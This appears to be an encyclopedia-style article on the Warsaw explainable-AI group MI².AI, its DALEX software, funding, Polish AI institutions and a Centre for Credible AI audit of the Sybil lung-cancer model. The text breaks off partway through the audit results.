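# MI².AI in Polish and European AI research and policy

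## The group, its funders and its software, 2016–2024

MI².AI, also written MI2.AI, is a research group in Warsaw that works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which covers methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gives particular outputs. Przemysław Biecek, a statistician and computer scientist, formed the group in 2016. Its members come mainly from the mathematics and computer science faculties of the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw, and Biecek is a professor at both universities. They write open-source software, publish research on explanation methods and apply those methods, mostly in medicine and more recently in space technology.

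Biecek came to the subject from statistics and biology. His curriculum vitae, *Wykaz opublikowanych prac naukowych* (Biecek, 2022), lists degrees in software engineering and mathematical statistics from Wrocław in 2003, a doctorate in mathematics in 2007 and a habilitation, the Polish qualification for senior academic posts, in biomedical engineering in 2013. The first grant on the group's own list, MLGenSig, also combined these fields. It began in 2017 and dealt with patterns across several kinds of genetic data. The group's undated membership page, *The Team*, lists 21 members, 16 of them students.

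The case for XAI starts with the size of modern models. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees can have thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why the model gave one patient a high risk score and another a low one. A model can also be accurate on past data for the wrong reason. A model for lung scans might do well in testing because it has picked up a mark left by the scanner of a hospital that treats the sickest patients, and it would then fail everywhere else. In a grant summary published by the National Science Centre (NCN), the state funder of basic research, the group argued more generally that high performance alone does not make a model appropriate and that people should scrutinise its decision rules, especially in personalised medicine and in regulated fields.

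### How DALEX explains a prediction

DALEX, the group's main software, began as a package for R, a programming language for statistics. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018) presents the package as a collection of "explainers", each of which examines one aspect of a model, such as how well it performs, which inputs matter most to it, how its output changes with one input, or how it arrived at a single prediction. The explainers are model-agnostic, meaning that they use only a model's inputs and outputs and not its internal structure, so they can compare a neural network with a simple regression. *dalex* (2020) describes a version for Python, a language more common in machine learning. The group wrote this version from scratch and added interactive charts and tools for checking fairness, meaning whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others.

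To explain a single prediction, DALEX can split it into parts that add up:

prediction = average prediction + sum of contributions

In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of lung cancer. Its average estimate over a set of patients is 0.10, and its estimate for one patient is 0.45. The explanation assigns +0.20 to smoking, +0.10 to age and +0.05 to the size of a nodule on the scan, and 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45.

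The software gets these numbers by repeated averaging. It starts from the model's average prediction, 0.10. It then gives every patient in the set this patient's smoking history, leaves their other data unchanged, and averages the predictions again. The new average is 0.30, so smoking contributes 0.20. Next it also gives everyone this patient's age, and the average rises to 0.40. Once it has done the same with nodule size, every input has this patient's value, so the average equals the model's prediction for this patient, 0.45.

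The contributions describe the model rather than the disease. A value of +0.20 for smoking means that the patient's smoking history raised the model's output by 0.20, whether or not the model is right about smoking. The values also depend on the comparison set, so the same history would contribute much less if the patient were compared with heavy smokers.

The order of the steps can also change the explanation, even when the patient and the model stay the same. Suppose the invented model treats smoking as more dangerous in older patients, so that the two inputs interact. If the software fixes age first, age may raise the average by only 0.04, and smoking, now second, accounts for the remaining 0.26.

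Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders. With three inputs there are six orders. If nodule size adds 0.05 in each of them, only the relative position of smoking and age matters, and each comes first in half of the orders:

| Input | Smoking before age | Age before smoking | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.23 |
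| Age | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Nodule size | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually averages over a random sample of orders. SHAP, a widely used explanation method from 2017, is based on the same principle.

Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it also hides the interaction that made the order matter. The group's iBreakDown method reports the interaction separately. In the example, it would give smoking +0.20, age +0.04, the combination of the two +0.06 and nodule size +0.05. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) tested the method on a benchmark, found interactions in about 71% of the explanations, and argued from this that purely additive explanations simplify too much. The figure needs some caution because the method also detected interactions in additive models, which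 by definition have none.

### Funders and grants

Three Polish institutions matter for the group's finances. The National Science Centre (NCN) funds basic research, which its fifth-anniversary brochure, *5 lat NCN*, describes as work aimed mainly at new knowledge and not at direct commercial use. The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR) funds applied research, where the applicant promises something that others can use. The Foundation for Polish Science (FNP) gives awards to individual researchers and distributes European Union money for larger projects. Biecek won two FNP awards, in 2010 and 2012, but the group's list of grants for 2016–2024 includes none from FNP. The foundation later made a large grant for the Centre for Credible AI, which opened in 2025.

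NCN funded the methods through the group's DALEX grant, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and had three strands, according to *Research grants*, the group's own list. The first strand fitted a simple, readable model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. The second broke individual predictions into contributions, and the third traced how a model's output changes with one or two inputs. Pilot versions of several tools already existed in 2017, so the grant extended work in progress.

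HOMER (2020–2025) had a more ambitious plan, which was to move from explaining finished models to changing how people build them. Biecek's curriculum vitae describes it as a grant for setting up a new research team. The plan included a common "grammar" for visual exploration of models, automated audits of fairness and bias, and explanations of how two models differ. One research question in the summary from the National Science Centre was whether Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players, would make it easier to compare models and to notice when a model's accuracy decays because the data have changed.

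ARES (2022–2026) studied the weaknesses of explanations. NCN funded it under PRELUDIUM BIS, a scheme that supports the training of doctoral students through research projects, according to PAP's *Niemal 668 mln zł na realizację badań podstawowych* (2021). The project's NCN summary compares original and manipulated explanations for a financial problem, and builds on earlier papers by Biecek, the doctoral student Hubert Baniecki and colleagues. The attacks in those papers alter the data. An explanation of the kind described above averages over a comparison set, so someone who alters that set can change the explanation without changing the model. A company could in principle use this to make a model look less dependent on a sensitive input than it is. ARES aimed both to find such attacks and to develop explanations that withstand them. The possibility of such manipulation is a serious limitation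 for any plan to use explanations as audit evidence.

The total value of these grants is hard to determine. The group lists its grants, including those from NCN and the European Space Agency (ESA), without amounts, and NCN's summary of the DALEX grant also omits the amount.

The Warsaw University of Technology supported DeCoviD (2020–2022), a project on explainable diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung scans, and co-funded a 2024 project on brain tumours with Warsaw's medical university. An EU grant funds modelling for malaria trials in Ethiopia and Madagascar. DARLING (2022–2024) analysed legal and policy documents, starting with EU regulation of AI. In 2024 NCN began funding DeMeTeR, which studies the inner workings of diffusion models, the type used in many image generators.

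### X-LUNGS and the space projects

X-LUNGS was the group's main attempt in these years to turn its research into a working product. The system was meant to mark and measure abnormalities on chest CT scans and X-rays and show radiologists the reasons for its suggestions. NCBR funded it through INFOSTRATEG, a programme for strategic research in information technology. Warsaw University of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in the fight for healthy lungs* values the project at PLN 5,755,000, which may differ from NCBR's award.

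At the start of the project, Biecek promised cooperating hospitals a prototype within 12 to 18 months and a fully functional version in three years, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *Artificial intelligence will help diagnose lung disease*. The same page gives the project's dates as 1 October 2021 to 31 May 2025, but the group's own list gives its end year as 2024.

NCBR funds such projects in phases, and a steering committee decides after each phase which of them continue. gov.pl's *Lista projektów ocenionych przez Komitet Sterujący po fazie II realizacji projektów* (2025) covers five projects on medical images. X-LUNGS received 91 points, the second-highest score, and the committee recommended it and three others for the third phase. The fifth project received 32 points and was not recommended. This is the only outside numerical assessment of X-LUNGS, but the committee scored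 reports against the competition's rules and did not observe radiologists at work.

The main product is a model, CTSegMate. Radio Kielce's *Polski model AI oparty na największej na świecie bazie zdjęć klatki piersiowej* reports that the team developed it over three years with the Polish Lung Cancer Group, using 40,000 CT scans of Polish patients from 2010–2018, many of which were stored on compact discs. The data totalled 40 terabytes, and the computation took more than 180,000 processor hours. CTSegMate extracts information from old scans, automates part of the description and, according to Biecek, leaves doctors more time for the features that matter to the diagnosis. The group also used language models to turn radiologists' old reports into structured training data.

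Descriptions of the database's size differ. The radio report describes it as the largest of its kind in the world, and Biecek told the university that one of its datasets, PLIST, would be the world's largest publicly available collection of chest CT scans. The project's own site, xLungs, describes it only as the largest database of lung patients in Poland. The university also announced that other research teams would get access to three datasets. This may be the more lasting result, since people can use the datasets without using the model.

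There is little evidence that CTSegMate is in clinical use. Neither the university's pages nor Research in Poland (2025) names a hospital that uses it in routine diagnosis. According to the university's later account, the team had developed and tested first versions of the models and was looking for more medical partners to help test and implement them. The Polish Lung Cancer Group and the Children's Clinical Hospital in Warsaw worked on the project, and a second Warsaw hospital supplied data, but all three helped build the system, so they are not independent users. In March 2025, Research in Poland (2025) still described what the model "will" do for doctors.

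The two ESA projects were about trust in models that work with data from space. PINEAPPLE (2023–2025) dealt with estimating soil properties and detecting methane from hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than an ordinary photograph. PINEBERRY (2024–2025), which the group carried out with the company KP Labs, concerned the operation of space missions. Its stated product was a catalogue of security and explainability issues, meant to guide the validation of machine-learning models before operators rely on them. The group also wanted to show that explanations can improve a model as well as justify it, for instance by revealing errors for developers to correct.

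The group's description of PINEBERRY sets out a plan and doesn't cover what ESA or KP Labs did with the catalogue. MASCOTS (2025), which Biecek lists in *Publications*, may be connected with the project, since its first author, Dawid Płudowski, worked on PINEBERRY and the subjects overlap. The paper presents a method for explaining models that work on time series, such as a stream of sensor readings. The method produces counterfactuals, which are versions of the signal changed as little as possible so that the model gives a different answer.

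### Use outside the group

DALEX has spread much more widely than CTSegMate. In November 2026 FNP gave Biecek a prize for popularising science. In the foundation's announcement, *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska*, Baran reports that DALEX has been downloaded more than two million times.

That is a large number for specialist software from a university group, so it is very unlikely that only the group's friends and students have tried the package. But the number of users cannot be worked out from it, because one person may download the package again with every update or on every new machine, and automated systems that test other software download copies that nobody opens. FNP gives only the total, without separate figures for R and Python or for each year. The total also does not distinguish a student who runs the package once for an assignment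 from a bank that checks every credit model with it. Better evidence of use in practice would be a bank's or hospital's validation procedure that requires DALEX, or a case where an explanation led someone to correct or withdraw a model.

There is some other evidence of adoption, though it is limited. The developers wrote in *dalex* that the R package's user base had grown significantly and that users had requested many features, which at least implies that some people worked with it closely enough to want more. In a talk at a Polish statistics congress, Chlebus (2024) listed DALEX alongside LIME, SHAP and InterpretML, three internationally known tools, as part of best practice in explaining models. This recognition came from outside the group but close to it, as Marcin Chlebus also works at the University of Warsaw.

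Teaching has probably helped the tools spread. Biecek and the statistician Tomasz Burzykowski published a textbook on the methods, *Explanatory Model Analysis*, in 2021. It won a prize from the computer science committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences, and Biecek has used it to teach a course at the University of Warsaw. Some graduates of such courses presumably use the tools at work, but there seems to be no count of how many.

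In 2021 Biecek founded Solutions42.ai, a consultancy that trains clients' staff, develops software, builds new models and validates existing ones. In *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, he presents the company as a way to share 15 years' experience of research and development for universities and for firms such as Samsung, IBM and Disney. His work for those firms was earlier in his career, and the page does not name them as clients of Solutions42.ai.

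The company also gives Biecek a commercial interest. It sells the kind of checking that the group's research recommends, and demand will tend to rise if customers or legislators insist on explainable models. This is relevant when he speaks about what the law should require, though it is no reason to discount his statements about trustworthy AI, many of which predate the company. He is open about the connection and describes the company and the research group on the same page of his personal website.

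## The IDEAS institute and the group's position in Polish AI research, 2021–2026

In 2021, the Polish state agency NCBR set up IDEAS NCBR, an AI research centre in Warsaw, as a limited company and held all the shares. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski came up with the idea and became the company's president. He and Biecek are professors in the same faculty of the University of Warsaw, so IDEAS NCBR and MI².AI have probably competed for some of the same students.

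### The company and the ELLIS unit

NCBR tasked the company with improving researchers' skills, increasing the number of research projects and bringing researchers and businesses closer together. The company also wanted to turn its algorithms into commercial products, according to IDEAS NCBR's *Who are we?* A scientific council of outside experts advised on research policy and the hiring of group leaders. In October 2023 it had eight members (IDEAS NCBR, 2023), including Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, who chaired it, and Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI) in Berlin. Samek's institute later became the strategic partner of the Centre for Credible AI (CCAI), which Biecek directs at the Warsaw University of Technology.

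In November 2023 the company joined ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. ELLIS is a network of machine-learning researchers with local units, which it admits mainly on the quality of their research. The Warsaw unit was the 41st and the first in Poland (ELLIS, 2023). Its director is Tomasz Trzciński, who works on computer vision.

One of the unit's six research areas was interpretable AI, which is also MI².AI's subject. Sankowski had a European grant for EXALT, a project on explainable algorithms, which ELLIS (2025) describes alongside work on energy-efficient computer vision, robotics and protecting power grids. IDEAS therefore had its own research on explainability from early on, and there is no sign that it relied on Biecek's group.

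### The 2024 dispute

On 19 July 2024 the company's supervisory board opened a competition for president. The two candidates were Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik, who headed a department for AI in cybersecurity at NASK, a state research institute. The board chose Borowik on 25 September and he took over on 1 October, according to the company's notice (IDEAS NCBR, 2024). The notice describes Borowik's career but does not explain why the board preferred him. TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry over research center management* dates the change to June, which conflicts with the company's dates.

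TVP World reports mass resignations at the centre. Sankowski told Polish media that all the team leaders were outraged. Holders of European Research Council (ERC) grants, which are awarded on scientific merit, appealed against the decision, with support from other scientists. On 3 October Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024) and 38 other recipients of awards from the weekly *Polityka* asked the prime minister to explain the decision and withdraw it. They also supported an increase of PLN 300 million in NCN's grant for 2025. The proposed increase mattered more directly to MI².AI, since NCN pays for much of the group's research on methods.

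The science ministry replied that the competition had been open and transparent. A deputy minister added that the company had lost PLN 28 million in 2023 and had earned very little. Critics answered that the centre existed for long-term research, not profit. The loss is a poor measure of the centre's research, because training young scientists and studying algorithms normally cost more than they earn for many years. But the company had promised to commercialise its results, so it was fair for the government to ask about revenue. The protesters wanted to know why Borowik was the better candidate, and neither the loss nor the fact that a competition was held explains that.

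The government did not reverse the appointment. Instead, in early October, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, promised a new institute headed by Sankowski. The Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications (PIIT), which represents the industry, welcomed this as a constructive solution. However, PIIT's *Stanowisko w sprawie długoterminowej strategii rozwoju kraju oraz transformacji technologicznej kluczowych sektorów* (2024) also criticised the crisis as a sign that the state was no longer choosing the heads of research bodies on merit.

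### The new institute and the end of the old company

The Council of Ministers created the IDEAS Research Institute on 25 February 2025, almost two months after the planned opening date. The founding regulation, Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025), makes it a state research institute under the ministers of digital affairs and defence. The science ministry had taken part in the original plan but has no supervisory role. The institute's tasks include research on new technologies, their use in public administration, and work on military cybersecurity and national defence. Either minister can assign it further tasks. The state provided offices in Warsaw and PLN 20 million to start with.

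PIIT had objected to the plan two weeks earlier. Poland's AI policy of 2020 had proposed a "virtual" research institute, a network of existing institutions that would work together but stay independent. PIIT (2025) argued that a single central institute departed from that proposal and would be ineffective because the field is so broad. It wanted the central body to coordinate a network, and warned against an institute that took leading researchers away from the universities. This is a risk for MI².AI. Most of its members are students at two universities, and they could be attractive recruits for a state institute with competitive salaries, but there is no evidence that IDEAS has recruited from the group.

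The institute entered the official register on 15 April 2025, about two months before the CCAI opened. In July the deputy digital affairs minister told members of parliament that it had plans for 2025 and 2026 but no longer-term strategy, and was not in formal talks with any university (Standerski, 2025). He also said that when a minister commissions research from the institute, the ministry has the rights to the results and decides whether to share them. Outside researchers who want to check or reuse commissioned work therefore depend on that decision, although the institute can still publish research that no minister has commissioned. MI².AI, by contrast, has released its main software as open source.

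IDEAS NCBR continued to operate separately for most of 2025. In July its supervisory board advertised for another president (IDEAS NCBR, 2025). By the end of September the company was preparing to merge with Akces NCBR, another company wholly owned by NCBR. On 12 December 2025 Akces NCBR took over all of IDEAS NCBR's assets and contracts, and IDEAS NCBR ceased to operate. A notice on the IDEAS NCBR website states that the IDEAS Research Institute has no connection with the company's activities.

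The institute is legally a new body, not the company renamed, but there is a good deal of continuity in practice. Sankowski runs the institute, Trzciński is its research director, and it is now the ELLIS unit's main host.

### Closer ties with the universities and Europe

The institute's relations with the universities changed soon after Standerski's answer. The University of Warsaw, the Warsaw University of Technology and IDEAS signed an agreement on joint research projects, doctoral training and recommendations on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. Warsaw University of Technology's *Together for Artificial Intelligence and the digital economy* does not date the agreement, but it was probably signed after July 2025, when there were no formal talks. Since December 2025 both universities have also co-hosted the ELLIS unit, according to ELLIS's *Unit Warsaw*. These steps partly answer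 PIIT's objection, because they give the universities a formal place in at least one of the institute's main networks, but the institute could still hire away their staff.

In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), a consortium that includes IDEAS, won a European Commission competition to run a pilot virtual institute for AI research. The competition was part of RAISE, an EU initiative on AI in science with a pilot budget of €107 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). The University of Copenhagen leads ELAI, which has 33 partners and 21 supporting institutions in 17 countries. The partners include Oxford, Cambridge and the Swiss federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne. IDEAS is the only Polish partner, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS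 współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026).

The Commission has set aside €17 million for ELAI over five years. Split equally among the 33 partners, this would be about €100,000 a year each, enough for perhaps one or two researchers. The actual shares may be quite different, but the money alone is unlikely to change the institute much. Access to the other partners is probably worth more. The laboratory is due to start work on 1 January 2027, once the partners have signed the grant agreement.

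Trzciński expects both the ELLIS unit and the institute to benefit from shared European funding. This could allow researchers at the two Warsaw universities to take part in ELAI even though their universities are not partners. It is not known whether MI².AI will take part.

### Biecek's relation to IDEAS

There is no known record of Biecek holding a post at either the IDEAS company or the institute. He was not on the company's scientific council in October 2023. IDEAS NCBR's *ELLIS Society* linked six ELLIS members with the company, and he was not among them. The February 2025 ELLIS profile of the Warsaw unit does not mention him either. ELLIIT's *Focus Period halmstad University 2026*, a biography for a Swedish research programme, describes him as a professor at the University of Warsaw and director of the CCAI.

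This evidence does not rule out a connection. Most of it dates from before the universities began co-hosting the ELLIS unit, and it does not cover the new institute's staff or scientific council. Biecek could also have advised IDEAS informally.

His position in the 2024 dispute is also unclear. He did not sign the *Polityka* award-holders' letter, but only recipients of the weekly's prizes or scholarships could sign it, so the absence of his name means little. Whether he supported the ERC grant holders' appeal is unknown.

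The best-documented link between IDEAS and the group is the 2026 Witold Lipski Prize, a Polish award for computer scientists. IDEAS has organised the past three editions with the Kosciuszko Foundation. The jury awarded two main prizes of PLN 25,000 each, to Hubert Baniecki and to Michał Nauman, who works on reinforcement learning. Baniecki is a doctoral student at the University of Warsaw, a researcher at the CCAI and a co-author of DALEX. Nauka w Polsce's *Badacze sztucznej inteligencji laureatami 22. edycji Nagrody im. Witolda Lipskiego* (2026) describes his current work, which uses game theory to explain models that combine several types of data, such as text and images.

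The prize is evidence that specialists outside the group value Baniecki's research, but it doesn't establish a partnership between the CCAI and IDEAS, since neither winner needed a connection with the organisers. The jury also gave an honourable mention to Kamil Deja, who works at both the Warsaw University of Technology and IDEAS. Deja studies how to break down the decisions of diffusion models into concepts people can understand, a subject close to MI².AI's DeMeTeR project. The two organisations therefore overlap in their research and partly in their university affiliations, though there is no known formal link between Biecek and IDEAS.

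Their purposes and resources are quite different:

| | MI².AI and the CCAI | IDEAS Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Explaining, testing and auditing AI models | AI research more broadly, including defence and public administration |
| Legal form | A research group across two universities and a centre at one of them | A state research institute under two ministers |
| Funding | Mostly grants for particular projects, with a larger EU-funded grant from FNP for the CCAI | PLN 20 million from the state at the start, a further subsidy and research grants |
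| Main European ties | Fraunhofer HHI | ELLIS and ELAI |

The science ministry awarded the subsidy of about PLN 1.39 million in December 2025 (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego, 2025). The institute's position gives it direct access to government but also lets ministers influence its work. Biecek's group is freer to choose its subjects but can pursue them only while it keeps winning grants.

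### Explainable AI at the Jagiellonian University

Like MI².AI, a group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków has done internationally recognised work on XAI. Bartosz Zieliński, who directs the university's AI centre, was one of the ELLIS members at IDEAS NCBR, a formal connection to the institute that Biecek apparently lacks. In 2026 Zieliński and colleagues, including researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, presented a method called DAVE.

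DAVE explains the decisions of vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. It produces a map of the parts of the image that most influenced a decision. On a chest X-ray, for example, the map could show whether a model had reacted to a nodule or to a mark left by the scanner.

Earlier methods often gave blurred or unstable maps for vision transformers, partly because some of the signals inside these models come from the network's structure rather than the image. DAVE uses knowledge of that structure to separate these signals from the ones that reflect the image, and also filters out local instability. It performed as well as or better than existing methods on all the groups of vision transformers the researchers tested, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Naukowcy opracowali metodę, która pozwala lepiej zrozumieć decyzje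 modeli AI* (2026).

DAVE can use what is known about a model's structure to clean up an explanation, which DALEX's model-agnostic approach cannot do. For now, DAVE works only with vision transformers, but the Kraków team is trying to extend it to models for text and for text combined with images.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field, selected the DAVE paper as a "Spotlight" in 2026, a distinction given to 536 of 23,918 submissions (about 2.2%). The selection is strong evidence of the paper's scientific standing, but DAVE has had much less time than DALEX to find users. In June 2026 the team was still preparing the code for release and had received its first enquiries from researchers in the United States and China.

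## The Centre for Credible AI and the work with Fraunhofer HHI, 2022–2026

Biecek had been writing with Wojciech Samek of Fraunhofer HHI for several years when the Centre for Credible AI (CCAI) opened in 2025. Fraunhofer HHI, in Berlin, is the centre's strategic partner. Samek jointly heads HHI's AI department and is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin, according to *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*, a profile by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD.

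In 2022 both men co-wrote *Explainable AI Methods*, a five-author introduction to the field by Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues. It covers 17 methods for engineers and data scientists who are new to XAI. One is Break-Down, the Warsaw group's way of splitting a prediction into contributions. Another is layer-wise relevance propagation, an early method from Berlin, which starts from a neural network's output and passes the score back through the layers until each pixel or word has a share of it. Unlike Break-Down, it needs access to the inside of the network.

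### Explanations that question a model

In their ICML position paper, *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) start from the observation that people want explanations for very different purposes. A bank customer who has been refused a loan wants a short reason in plain language, while an engineer testing the same credit model wants to know where it fails and will accept a complicated answer. An explanation that suits the customer may be useless to the engineer.

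They call explanations for users BLUE XAI and explanations for developers and auditors RED XAI, after the teams that defend and attack computer systems in security exercises. They complain that researchers judge both by the standards of BLUE XAI. For example, reviewers often ask for a study with ordinary users even when only developers will see the explanation.

In medical imaging, for example, researchers sometimes mark an explanation as wrong if it highlights a different area from the tumour that a doctor has outlined. But the explanation may correctly show that the model is using the wrong part of the image, which a developer needs to know. Biecek and Samek conclude that the field needs many more methods for finding faults in models and for extracting knowledge from models that work well.

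Their evidence that researchers neglect this work is fairly thin. They discuss about a dozen review papers, mostly highly cited ones from 2023, and find that most focus on trust, fairness and lay users, but reviews are an imperfect guide to what researchers do. They also concede that companies may keep their best debugging tools secret, in which case the work is less rare than it looks.

A more basic objection comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations that justify a model, and that every model needs testing. They add that "interpretable" models can also be hard to check, since a linear regression can have hundreds of variables.

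This is a good argument for testing, but it does not settle whether a hospital should choose the complex model. If a simple model is just as accurate and easier to check, Rudin's advice still holds. Explanations can also mislead developers, so technical skill is not enough to make them safe to rely on. A later paper, *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025), cites a 2020 study in which data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and became too confident in their models.

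*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues instead that the field is confused because researchers often fail to specify what they are explaining. "Why did the model give this patient a high risk score?" is a question about the model, while "Why is this patient at high risk?" is about the disease. Doctors and developers can each ask either question, so sorting explanations by audience does not remove the ambiguity. The two views are compatible, though, since a study could state both its audience and its question.

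Other researchers have adopted the RED and BLUE labels without giving priority to RED. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) divides the BLUE audience further by expertise. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) treats both kinds as necessary, with RED XAI for developers and auditors and BLUE XAI for public accountability. This seems right, because a rejected loan applicant cannot do much with a bank's internal test report. Biecek and Samek also call the two complementary, but they give priority to RED because they consider it the area where research is most lacking.

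### From explanation to "Model Science"

*Model Science* widens the argument from explanations to the study of trained models in general. Data scientists typically compare many models on one dataset, whereas Biecek and Samek propose examining one model with many datasets, including artificial ones. Their main reason is the rise of foundation models, large general models that people adapt to tasks the developers never planned for, often without access to the training data.

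The proposed discipline has four parts. Verification asks whether a model works and explanation asks how. Control means changing its behaviour, preferably without training it again from the beginning, and the interface is the way people explore the model and learn when to trust it. Verification is the most developed part, with a scale of evaluation levels. The examples in this table are invented:

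| Level | Test | Example for a lung-scan model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None for the intended use | A hospital uses the model on children without checking that it works for them |
| 1 | Data used in training | Developers check the scans the model learned from |
| 2 | Similar data held back from training | They check a random tenth of the same collection |
| 3 | Data that differ in time, place or equipment | They check scans from another hospital |
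| 4 | A deliberate search for failures with limited access to the model | Testers alter scans and observe the output |
| 5 | The same search with full access | Testers also use the model's internal parameters |

The scale is useful because a company that says it has "validated" a model could mean almost any of these tests. But a good result at a higher level does not always make the lower levels unnecessary. A model might withstand deliberate attacks (level 4) and still do badly on scans from a new hospital (level 3).

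The section on control mainly reviews other people's methods, such as training language models on human feedback and editing the facts those models store. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments of its own. Biecek signed it as a member of the CCAI, but he and Samek credit older grants from NCN and NCBR with funding the work.

### The grant and the teams

FNP pays for the CCAI through International Research Agendas, a competition that uses EU money to create or expand research centres of international standing. A project can receive up to PLN 30 million. The whole programme has a budget of more than PLN 445 million, and by October 2025 ten projects had won over PLN 306 million of it, according to the Foundation for Polish Science's *Centre for Credible AI* (2025).

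The centres are supposed to work with business and foreign research institutions, and the foreign partner in this case is Fraunhofer HHI. FNP also required a commercialisation strategy, and Biecek said the challenge was to align it with the scientific aims, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *PLN 30 million for the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at WUT*.

The grant is PLN 29,971,105 for 2025–2029 and covers the project's entire cost. That is about PLN 6 million a year, slightly more than the stated value of the whole X-LUNGS project. In return, the Centre for Credible AI has promised auditing tools that it can commercialise, standards for auditing models, applications with partners such as the European Space Agency, and an independent observatory to monitor widely used AI systems. The news it published up to February 2026 covers research papers and its opening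 ceremony but none of these four things, though it still has until 2029 to deliver them.

Work began on 1 June 2025, according to Warsaw University of Technology, and the formal inauguration followed on 7 October. The plan was for about 20 researchers in four teams. Biecek was to lead the technical analysis of models, Janusz Hołyst the study of models as complex systems, Katarzyna Budzyńska the human side of AI safety, and Dariusz Plewczyński bioinformatics.

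This plan has changed. In May 2026, the Centre for Credible AI's *Our team* page listed Biecek as the leader of the RED-XAI team and the leaders of the other three teams as "to be announced". Those teams work on human-centred explanation (BLUE-XAI), life sciences (BIO-XAI) and physics (PHYS-XAI). Hołyst, Budzyńska and Plewczyński did not appear on the page, and there is no public explanation for their absence.

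The university had already been looking for replacements, or perhaps for the first people to hold the posts. In October 2025 it advertised for a leader of the human-centred team in *Konkurs adiunkt lider XAI4Human WP4*, and in January 2026 for a leader of the complex-systems team in *Informacja o konkursie adiunkt lider ComplexSystems*. Both posts offered PLN 255,000–320,000 a year before tax. The results of these competitions do not seem to be public.

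The centre had more success recruiting other researchers. The May 2026 page lists 19 besides Biecek, close to the planned number. Several, including Hubert Baniecki and Dawid Płudowski, came from MI².AI, so the centre is partly an expansion of that group. Without leaders for three of the four teams, its research was likely to remain concentrated on Biecek's subject.

FNP described the CCAI as the first centre in the programme dedicated to AI. The same programme now also funds the Center of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Life Sciences, which works on biomedical problems under Paweł Dłotko at the University of Warsaw. Its subject overlaps with the BIO-XAI team's, and the two centres may compete for the same specialists.

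### The audit of Sybil

The centre's most detailed work so far is an audit of Sybil, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer over six years from a single low-dose CT scan. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans from an American screening trial, and researchers have since tested it on several other populations. Those tests measure Sybil's accuracy by comparing its predictions with later diagnoses, but they cannot identify which parts of a scan produced a prediction.

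Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, therefore altered the scans and recorded how the predictions changed. Their framework, S(H)NAP, has two procedures. SHNAP removes nodules, small growths that may or may not be cancerous, and uses a generative model to fill the gaps with healthy-looking tissue. SNAP takes a nodule from one patient and inserts it at a chosen point in another patient's lungs.

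For a patient with three nodules, SHNAP creates all eight combinations of nodules present and removed, and runs Sybil on each. It then uses a version of Shapley values to divide the result:

Sybil's score ≈ background + effect of each nodule + effect of each pair of nodules

The background is the score for the scan with every nodule removed. Scores are in log-odds, where zero means a probability of 50%, and must be converted to give a percentage risk. In most scans, the separate effects of the nodules alone reproduced Sybil's scores almost perfectly. Adding the effects of pairs of nodules accounted for the scores in nearly all the other scans, except some with unusually large nodules, which the generative model had trouble replacing.

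The team trained the generative model on scans from the same screening trial and analysed scans from two other collections. The first, LUNA25, has 4,069 scans. Each cancer was confirmed by biopsy, and each benign case by two years without change. The second has 243 scans, with a higher proportion of severe cases and detailed annotations by radiologists.

The method only works if Sybil responds to the altered scans as it would to real ones. Two radiologists classified 40 small pieces of scan, half showing real healthy tissue and half with a nodule removed. They were right 57% of the time, which is not statistically different from guessing. With only 40 samples, though, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the fakes, and a neural network may detect traces that a radiologist does not. More reassuringly, Sybil's output barely changed when the team replaced random areas of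 the lungs with generated tissue, so the replacement process alone probably did not cause the large effects.

Some of the results were favourable to Sybil. Inserted nodules raised the score more in the upper lobes of the lungs than lower down, in line with established clinical risk models, and had the same effect in the left and right lungs. In one false alarm, nodules accounted for 60% of the predicted risk, but nearly all of this came from a large, dense growth that a radiologist would also have found suspicious.

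Other cases were worse. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes attached to the chest. In a patient with cancer, Sybil predicted a high risk, which would count as a success in an ordinary accuracy test, but nearly the whole score came from the background and the malignant nodules contributed almost nothing in total.

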